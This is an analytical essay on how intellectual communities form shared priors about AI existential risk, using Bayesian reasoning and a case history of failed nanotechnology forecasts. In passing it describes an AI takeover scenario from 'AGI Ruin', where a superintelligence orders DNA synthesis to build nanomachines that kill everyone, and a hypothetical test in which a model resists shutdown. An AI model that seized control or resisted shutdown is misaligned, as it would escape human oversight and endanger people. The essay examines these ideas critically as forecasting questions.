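# How intellectual communities form shared priors on AI risk, and whether those priors are evidence-based

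## What is a shared prior, and who holds one about AI risk?

A shared prior is a starting belief that most members of a community hold and rarely argue for from scratch. Communities that discuss the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have such beliefs about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In some, most people start from the view that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing such a catastrophe this century, while in others most start from the view that the chance is very small. Critics say the worried communities adopted their belief without good evidence, or against it, and some add that several of the same people once expected self-copying molecular machines with similar confidence. The sceptics also start from a prior, so one can ask whether theirs is based on good evidence too.

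### Bayes' rule and the starting point

The word "prior" comes from probability theory. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability the same person gives it afterwards. What links the two is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. It measures the strength of the evidence, and a ratio of 1 means that the observation has no bearing on the claim at all. In the odds form, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

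posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so a probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying that year. Of those who died, 57% were at least 75 years old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The ratio of these percentages is about 10, so learning that the person was at least 75 raises the odds of death about tenfold. This is strong evidence, but it raises the probability of death to only about 8%, so the person probably survived.

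Now take two people, one who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and one who puts it at 0.1%. These were the median starting forecasts of a worried and a sceptical group that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together in 2023 for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Suppose both people see the same piece of evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10.

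| | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 1 to 3 | 10 to 3 | about 77% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |

Neither person has made a mistake, yet they are now 76 percentage points apart instead of 25, and the worried person's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's. So a disagreement that survives the evidence does not prove that somebody ignored it. A second independent observation of the same strength would bring the sceptic to about 9%, and a third to about 50%, but evidence that strong may be hard to find. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic whom one of their more informative forecasting questions would move from 1% to 3.37%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

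Real disputes are harder to settle because people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A doctor can find out how often sick and healthy patients test positive, but there is no set of past cases, some ending in AI catastrophe and some not, in which to count how often a given warning sign appeared. Suppose a laboratory reports that a model resisted shutdown in a test. A worried person may think this result is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. A sceptic may think it equally likely in both, in which case the result should not change the sceptic's estimate of the risk.

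Philosophers have not settled where a prior should come from, a question they call the problem of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two sides of the dispute. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, which means roughly that a person's probabilities must fit together. On that view, a person may start with a 25% or a 0.1% probability of AI catastrophe. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, and many of them want a person to spread probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. But the answer then depends on how one lists the possibilities. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives a 50% probability of catastrophe, while "extinction, collapse or neither" gives 67%, because two of the three possibilities are catastrophes.

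In practice a prior is seldom a pure guess, because the posterior from one round of updating becomes the prior for the next. A figure of 25% may reflect years of reading or little more than the company a person keeps, and we cannot tell which from the number alone. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. Both are generalisations from history, so having some evidence for a prior does not settle which of the two is better.

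### Four meanings of "evidence-based"

People who argue over whether a belief about AI is evidence-based may have any of four claims in mind:

- Evidence caused the belief.
- The evidence now available supports it, however the person came by it.
- The belief changes when the evidence changes.
- It belongs to a set of forecasts that proves accurate.

A belief can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a student starts to worry about AI because all her friends do, her belief did not come from evidence, unless her friends are a reliable guide. The belief may still be well supported, and dismissing it because of its origin would be a fallacy. Someone can also form a view from good evidence and keep it after that evidence is out of date. A critic who shows that a community got its belief from science fiction has shown something about the belief's cause, but not whether the belief is true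 or now has support.

"Support" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incremental evidence, which raises the probability of a claim, from total evidence, which determines how probable the claim is once everything is counted. The sceptic in the table received strong incremental evidence for catastrophe but was right to remain 99% confident that it will not happen. "There is evidence for AI catastrophe" and "on the evidence, AI catastrophe is unlikely" can therefore both be true, and people could avoid many arguments by saying which kind of evidence they mean.

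A person can respond to evidence faithfully, updating by Bayes' rule, and still hold absurd beliefs for a long time because they started from an absurd prior. In theory, only a prior of exactly 0 or 1 makes someone immovable, but in practice a sufficiently extreme one has nearly the same effect. One way to check whether people respond to evidence is to ask them in advance what would change their minds, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with questions that resolve by 2030.

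Accuracy sounds like the most objective test, but it is the hardest to apply to forecasts of existential catastrophe. A single forecast of 25% is compatible with either outcome, so one can only score a set of forecasts. About a quarter of the events to which a forecaster gave 25% should happen. Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to record it, so forecasters have to be judged on nearer-term questions instead. Someone who always predicts little change may do well on those questions and still miss a rare, large change. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a good record on the 2030 questions should make anyone trust a forecast for 2100.

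### The groups

Seven groups recur in the debate about AI risk. Some are movements that people join, others are professions, and one, superforecasters, consists of people with a record of accurate forecasts.

The extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes extropianism as the belief that humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" mind. Extropians discussed nanotechnology and superhuman AI on their mailing lists, and some later joined the newer communities.

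The rationalist community grew from the late 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. Brennan names the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier written on the extropian lists, as its founder. Its members want to form true beliefs and make good decisions, and they use the language of priors themselves. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, has a tutorial called *Introduction to Bayes' rule* that explains the odds form to beginners using an example of sick and healthy patients. Members do not all agree about AI. Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias, has argued against Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly machines would overtake people.

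Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It is a main source of money and recruits for work on AI risk, and many of its members also belong to the rationalist community. But many effective altruists work on something else. Brennan mentions people who try to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets, and others who share the worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

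The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, forecasters and writers who work on preventing catastrophe from AI. It draws heavily on rationalists and effective altruists. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of its experts and found more dissent than he expected. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, while two explicitly rejected it, and some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow decay of human institutions. Several faulted their own field for insularity and too little independent thought. McLean chose the small sample partly for diversity of opinion, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and where views are among the most pessimistic. The interviews therefore show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion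 is.

Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data, in universities and companies. Most do not work on catastrophic risk, and the most famous researchers in the field publicly disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton and Bengio have since warned of catastrophe, while LeCun considers the danger negligible. Many AI safety researchers are also machine-learning researchers, so any tally of what "AI experts" think depends on who it includes.

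AI ethics researchers study harms such as algorithmic bias, breaches of privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. They tend to have their own conferences and often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the border between this field and AI safety is arbitrary, since both try to prevent harm from AI systems. They also argue that defining safety by catastrophic risks from future systems keeps ethics researchers out of conversations where they belong. Policy positions do not follow this border. The philosopher Émile Torres, who once supported the longtermist view that effects on the far future matter most, is now among the fiercest critics of the worried communities but still supports a moratorium on AI research.

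Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Most are generalists, and they can also be effective altruists. In the 2023 study, nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. All eleven worried participants were specialists. The researchers found them through the wider effective-altruist movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, a large effective-altruist funder that also paid for the study. Because the study compared two selected groups, it doesn't show how forecasters differ from experts in general.

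Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group several of these movements under the label TESCREAL, an acronym that begins with transhumanism and extropianism and ends with longtermism. Brennan, who writes in the movements' defence, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as holding them all. But Brennan grants that the label captures real assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share and rarely notice, such as that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both take these assumptions for granted. People can therefore share a prior about how much AI matters and still disagree widely about how likely it is to kill them.

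### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Members of these groups often state their belief as a "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term doesn't specify which event they mean, by what date, or on what condition, so comparing two people's numbers may not reveal whether they agree.

Consider the event. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction, or a collapse in which for at least a million years the population stays below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship of machines over eight billion well-fed people would not qualify. Most of the experts whom McLean interviewed had a wider definition in mind, the philosopher Toby Ord's, under which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the same dictatorship probably would qualify. The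 figures of a single person show how much this matters. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano’s doom model* sets out the estimates of Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher:

- 22% that AI takes over.
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and causes such as war for the other 9.
- 46% that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within those ten years.

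Any of the three could pass for his p(doom).

The time frame makes as much difference. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that some people mean death within five to ten years and others within 80 to 200. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy describes the view that today's language models will never reach general intelligence, but that whatever does reach it will be hard to control. Someone who thinks so can hold a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

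Estimates also differ in what they are conditional on. Some people give the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives, and others give the overall probability. If someone thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by a given date and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, their overall probability of catastrophe from superintelligence is 10%. A forecast may also assume that nobody tries to prevent the disaster, or that governments and companies do try.

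Shared priors are also harder to identify because some people report what their own reasoning suggests, while others report what they believe after allowing for the opinions of people they respect. Hinton has given both kinds of estimate, above 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking others' views into account. A reader who sees only one of these numbers cannot tell how much of it reflects Hinton's own evidence and how much reflects other people's.

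King adds that many people now quote a high p(doom) to show which side they are on. He labels the whole post speculation, drawn from arguments on Twitter, so it is poor evidence of how common the habit is. If the habit is at all common, some p(doom) figures partly reflect loyalty, and defining "doom" more carefully would not correct for that.

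## Was the belief in imminent nanotechnology held against the evidence?

Critics who compare the fear of AI with an earlier fear of nanotechnology have the history broadly right. Several people who shaped the worry about AI had previously expected self-copying molecular machines, some of them by about 2010. They believed that such machines were possible in principle and that they would arrive soon, two claims that are easily confused. The first had respectable support and nobody has refuted it, but the second rested mostly on the guesses of a few enthusiasts.

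### Drexler's programme

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects by placing molecules one at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the machines that would do this "assemblers". He argued that molecular machines can build other molecular machines because ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, already follow instructions to join small molecules in the right order. He expected engineers to design new proteins, use them to make simple tools, and use those to make better tools from stiffer materials than living things use. Eventually an assembler could copy itself, and if each copy took an hour, one assembler would become about 17 million within a day.

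The same arithmetic made the idea frightening. Drexler warned of replicators that escape and consume the living world, a scenario now called "grey goo", and of states that turn assemblers into weapons. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for the technology. The extropians took up the idea eagerly, since machines that rearrange molecules might repair ageing bodies and make most goods nearly free. Members also argued on their mailing list about "nanowar", the military use of such machines.

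In 1990, a fair reader could have accepted nanotechnology in principle, but nobody had data from which to derive a date for it. Living cells showed that molecular machines can exist, though not that dry, rigid, diamond-like ones can. Researchers at IBM had just spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses and moves single atoms with a sharp tip. But sliding atoms across a surface is far easier than bonding them into a machine. Drexler's detailed calculations came later, in his 1991 doctoral thesis. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, calls the thesis an impressive first attempt given the computers of the time, but adds that the wider scientific community has viewed its designs with extreme scepticism.

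### The race with nanotechnology

In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel (2022) quotes his reasoning at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest pieces of material that people could manipulate, whose trend would reach the atomic scale in about 2035. He set it aside because researchers using microscopes could already place single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. He then cited what he believed to be Drexler's latest estimate, 2013, and picked a date a few years earlier.

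A few months later, Yudkowsky (2000) put numbers on the guess in *The Plan to Singularity*. He started from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting nanotechnology in 2015. By interpolating between expert guesses and adjusting for later news, he arrived at a 65% chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015 and a 95% chance that it would come between 2002 and 2020, with the midpoint at 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, citing reported breakthroughs and announcements of massive investment. These figures assumed that progress would continue at its current rate and that no superhuman AI would intervene. They left at most a 5% chance that 2020 would pass without assemblers, as it did.

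The news that moved him probably had a likelihood ratio not much above 1 for assemblers being ten years away rather than a hundred, because scientists would have to learn to move atoms in either case. The investments were even weaker evidence. Most of what is called nanotechnology has little to do with assemblers, so a government could spend billions on it without bringing an assembler any closer. Even supporters of Drexler's vision complained that the field had drifted away from atomically precise machinery. Josh Hall, who wrote *Nanofuture*, compared this drift to the way AI researchers had turned from machines that learn skills to machines with skills built in.

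Yudkowsky admitted that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take. He was much more confident about the outcome, projecting that without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world because they lack the built-in limitations that helped prevent nuclear war. In a 1999 message to the extropians, reproduced in the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and expected nanowar before 2015.

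At current rates, he expected AI in 2020, about ten years after nanotechnology, and he concluded that somebody had to speed AI up. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, for an AI that could improve itself. A new nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would raise money for the work. He hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted the plan to the extropians on 1 January 2000 and rushed out a paper on AI design that May in time for the Foresight Gathering, and the institute was founded on 27 July.

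Garfinkel thinks fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of why the institute was founded, and Yudkowsky's plan supports this. An organisation that later became known for warning against AI began as an attempt to build it quickly, to escape a different catastrophe. Garfinkel concedes that he went looking for Yudkowsky's bad predictions, and that it may be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. But Yudkowsky's age matters less here than how he arrived at his date. He relied mostly on one expert, who was also the technology's chief advocate, and then shifted the date in the direction of his own excitement.

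By 2000 there was more reason than in 1990 to think assemblers were possible, since Drexler had published calculations and experimenters had used mechanical force to make chemical bonds. But there was still no good reason to expect assemblers within ten years, because nobody had built a working part of one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious about dates but ranked the danger equally high. His *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. Grey goo, an accidental nanotechnology disaster, comes sixth, because engineers could prevent it by making replicators depend on a rare chemical or by avoiding self-copying altogether.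 Bostrom says he offers the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

Bostrom justified the top place by arguing that a destructive replicator looks easier to build than a worldwide defence against replicators, so the world would be vulnerable for a period. He added that governments could not easily police the technology, because it needs no rare isotopes or large factories, and that states would have strong incentives to build up nanoweapons and to strike first in a crisis. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a passage in which he reasons that a superintelligence would shorten the vulnerable period, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

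All of these steps concern what would happen once the technology exists. Bostrom addresses whether it will exist only by stating in his list that nanotechnology "in a mature form" will permit self-copying robots the size of bacteria, and by referring to earlier writing. He wrote for readers who already shared the prior that assemblers were feasible and took it for granted.

### The scientists' objections

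Outside these circles, chemists were contesting exactly that assumption. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he gave two reasons why assemblers could not work:

- **Fat fingers.** To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site. Its manipulators would themselves consist of atoms, and there is no room for so many of them in so small a space.
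- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms of the manipulator would bond with the atom that they carry, so the machine could not let go.

Drexler replied in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between him and Smalley in December 2003. Drexler objected that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. An assembler would instead bring a whole reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes build things with great precision without fingers. Smalley answered that an assembler must then contain something like an enzyme. He argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted, such as crystals of silicon or metal. Drexler replied that his machines would use no enzymes, would operate without water, and would position molecules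 mechanically. Smalley remained unconvinced and ended by accusing him of frightening children.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley had criticized a machine that nobody had proposed. But Smalley had identified a real difficulty in getting a tool to release what it carries. Drexler could answer this only with calculations, because no one had done the experiment.

At Congress's request, the US National Research Council assessed whether molecular manufacturing was feasible as part of its 2006 review of federal nanotechnology research. The committee concluded that researchers could calculate the properties of such systems in theory but could not reliably predict which reactions they would manage, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. It also could not tell which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding investigators who could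 connect the theory to experimental demonstrations. Unlike Smalley, the committee did not declare assemblers impossible, but it gave no support to anyone who expected them soon.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

Two years later, people who study global catastrophes still ranked nanotechnology among the worst dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll of participants at a conference on the subject in Oxford that July. The participants gave their best guess of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. These were the median answers:

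| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

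The median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the most likely causes of extinction, but participants thought nanotechnology two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people. For AI, the median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI catastrophe that killed a billion people to kill everyone.

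Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out people who skipped a question, but some of those people may have meant that the probability was zero, in which case the true medians are lower. They also warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a category a higher total probability when it is split into named parts, and of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. The report does not state how many people answered, or how many of them knew any chemistry. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also more likely than most to take them seriously.

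One way to reach the survey's 5% is to give nanotechnology weapons a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of killing everyone if they do. Given the National Research Council's review, the 50% was not absurd over 92 years, though nothing in the review supports it. By 2008 a fair reader could still give assemblers a substantial chance of arriving this century, while being very unsure, but a date in the next few years, as Yudkowsky had forecast, had become hard to defend. Eight of the ten years he had allowed in 2000 had passed, and no experimenter had placed even a pair of carbon atoms on diamond by mechanical force.

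### Carbon on diamond

That was the first goal of the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had started in the early 2000s to try to build an assembler. According to titotal's history of the group, it chose to work with diamond and related carbon structures, called diamondoid, because they are exceptionally strong and stiff. It planned to demonstrate a single step of construction, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run many assembly processes in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It aimed to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

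The single step is an example of mechanosynthesis, which means using mechanical force to bring molecules together so that they react at a chosen place. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random. In one of the collaboration's designs, which titotal works through, the step goes like this:

1. A tool holds a pair of carbon atoms. The tool is a small diamondoid cage with two germanium atoms at its corners, and the carbon pair hangs from these.
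2. The operator lowers the tool until the carbon pair also bonds to the diamond surface. Calculations put the energy of this state about 3 electronvolts below that of the starting state, so the reaction happens readily. (An electronvolt is a unit of energy, and an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms takes three to four of them to break.)
3. The operator pulls the tool away. This takes about 5 electronvolts, which the pull can supply, and it should leave the carbon on the surface.

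The last step can fail because the pull can break either set of bonds, and the atoms end up with less energy if the carbon leaves with the tool. When the theorists simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave its carbon behind in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. They also calculated that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, and that a tool could tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbour and become useless. These failures are a more precise form of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. The group later published a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal finds it unlikely that the atoms would always end in the higher-energy state, but says he does not know the method well enough to judge.

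Only an experiment could settle the matter, and almost everyone in the collaboration was a theorist. The exception was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He had criticised the whole programme in a 2004 debate with one of its supporters, and had called even the basic carbon-placing reaction nearly impossible in practice. He still thought it was worth trying, and his project began in 2008.

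Moriarty's group never got as far as placing carbon. In correspondence with titotal, he describes ten months of work on diamond that yielded only a few blurred images. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether the carbon has gone where it should. The group needed an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip, because the reaction depends on force. The microscope can show single atoms only if the atoms at the end of its tip are in good order. On silicon, an operator can repair a damaged tip in place by applying a voltage or by pressing it into the surface, which coats it with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1200 °C and cooling.

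The group switched to silicon after about a year and did much better. It operated an atomic-scale switch by mechanical force alone, which is real mechanosynthesis, though it added no atoms. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. titotal does not count the failure against the researchers, since most ambitious research fails, and he notes that they had less money than they wanted. But the episode does count against confidence in predicted dates, because the upkeep of a microscope tip stopped the work, and that problem appears nowhere in the theoretical papers.

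By the mid-2010s, people close to the worried communities were much more guarded about nanotechnology. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism, found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible and little explicit attention to it in universities. The belief had changed with the evidence to some extent, at least among people who looked into it for a funder. Garfinkel remarks that it isn't clear when Yudkowsky dropped his early forecast.

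### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Nanotechnology reappeared as a weapon that a superintelligent AI might invent. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the results. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, which builds better machinery, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Drexler had proposed the same route from proteins to stiffer materials in 1986, with human engineers instead of an AI.

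titotal traced the phrase to a tweet that Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021 and found no match for it in the scientific literature. Torres had cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether. titotal thought the underlying research deserved a fairer hearing, which led him to the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration and to Moriarty. His own estimate is that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it ever comes. Moriarty told him that the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

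Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the scenario is only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and that a real one would probably find something better. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the scenario as a prediction. But a lower bound has to be attainable. If no sequence of steps leads to diamondoid machines, the scenario does not establish a minimum, and anyone who expects an AI to do at least that well needs a different reason.

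A more detailed reply came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in the discussion below titotal's post. He agreed that Drexler and the young Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to expect ordinary human science to deliver the technology in their lifetimes. But he thought that titotal had missed the crux, which is whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. Their opinions differed less than the tone of the debate might suggest:

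| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible | about 80% | 0–10% |
| Something similar is possible in some material | 95% | above 95%, but perhaps only modestly better than bacteria |
| Superintelligences would build a very powerful one within a few years | about 50% | below 50% |

Kokotajlo called his 50% a wild guess and gave diamondoid in particular only about 5%. titotal gave no figure for the last question but said his guess would still be no. He expects experiments to be the bottleneck, because an AI would either have to work at the pace of people in laboratories or first have an automated laboratory built. Kokotajlo replied that people could carry out the AI's instructions and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two. They also disagreed over whether a million superintelligences would exist by 2030 and cooperate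 with one another. By this point they were disagreeing mainly about AI, so facts about diamond could not have resolved the dispute.

Yudkowsky commented on titotal's post in November 2023 that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the strong bonds of diamond, but they also form the backbone of every protein. Proteins are vulnerable because weaker forces hold their folded shape. Supporters of the scenario infer that machines with strong bonds throughout could tear living cells apart. Critics answer that enzymes work because they are flexible. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that the supposed advantage of diamondoid machines was stiffness, which would let them work with atomic precision. Without stiffness,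 designers are likely to end up with something close to ordinary biology, including its random collisions and constant need for repair. One can therefore give up diamond and still claim that some dangerous replicator is possible, but that replicator would be more like an engineered germ.

Most versions of the case for AI catastrophe do not need nanotechnology, since a superintelligence might use a pandemic, control of weapons or persuasion instead. Kokotajlo added that the failure of an amateur's first guess about how to build something is very little evidence that it cannot be built. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have specified an airliner, yet some people rightly expected heavier-than-air flight. Such a failure is still some evidence, though. Suppose a person gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks that a tenth of that risk depends on nanotechnology, with no substitute available.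 If nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, their estimate should fall to about 23%. Someone who believes that the AI would always find another weapon need not lower their estimate, but in that case the nanotechnology scenario was never part of their evidence.

### Carbon on silicon

In 2023 titotal described research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis as fairly dead, but said it might revive. In related work since then, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they used mechanical force to place carbon pairs at chosen sites on a silicon surface. The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works for CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company.

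Their method inverts the usual microscope setup. Tall molecules standing on a surface serve as tools, and a flat silicon chip above them is the building site. Hydrogen covers the chip and keeps it from reacting. The operators remove two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive spot, remove an iodine atom that protects the end of the tool, and bring the two together at zero voltage, so that only force drives the reaction. As they pull back, the bond between the tool and its pair of carbon atoms breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip. The tool is a small diamondoid cage in which a germanium atom holds the carbon pair, much like the designs that the theorists had simulated two decades earlier.

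Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added carbon to carbon, turning two neighbouring pairs into chains of four atoms each. The four transfers in that sequence succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts, so for this reaction, at least, the tools usually released the atoms they carried. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that molecular tools of this kind can also remove atoms, and presents the work as a step towards technologies that people had considered infeasible.

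These experiments are still far from a factory. If the four transfers succeed or fail independently, an attempt from scratch would complete the eight-atom pattern without an error about 70% of the time. Even with a 97% success rate per step, a hundred-step run would succeed only about once in twenty attempts, so larger objects will need far better yields or a way to correct mistakes. The experiments were done on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with a new tool molecule for each transfer and a laboratory microscope to move everything. Nothing in them copied itself. The evidence also comes from a company with an interest in the technology.

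The evidence that people can build small structures by mechanosynthesis is stronger today than in 2008, because someone has now done it. It is still unknown whether a self-copying factory is possible, and human researchers are not close to building one. Anyone who expects such a factory within a few years has to assume that superhuman AI will arrive first and do the work, so the forecast about the factory can be no better supported than the forecast about AI.

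## How did the belief in AI catastrophe spread?

The fear of AI is older than the fear of nanotechnology, and the first people to write about the dangers of AI belonged to none of the communities that fear it today. The belief spread from a few mathematicians to mailing lists, then to blogs, donors and AI companies. Since 2023, some of the most famous AI researchers have shared it. Most of the people who spread the belief left written records, so we can examine whether they passed on evidence or only the belief at each step.

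### Mathematicians and mailing lists

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned that "the dominance of the machine" comes nearer as machines grow more efficient (quoted in Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). Wang takes Wiener to mean that a capable enough machine might question human control and then reverse it.

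The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, added the step that most later versions of the argument depend on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

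Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, and in 1965 nobody had data on whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder, so he passed on an argument without data to test it. He began the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but in a private note in 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

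Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted I. J. Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards, with physical extinction as one possibility. His evidence was mainly the steady growth of computing power, which supports his timeline much more than his claim of danger.

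The extropians got the idea of the singularity from Vinge and mostly looked forward to it. Yudkowsky had read Vinge as a teenager, and he argued about the singularity with Bostrom and Hanson on the extropian list. Around 2000 he started his own list, SL4, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. People joined SL4 because they already accepted that superhuman AI was coming, so members seldom had to argue for it.

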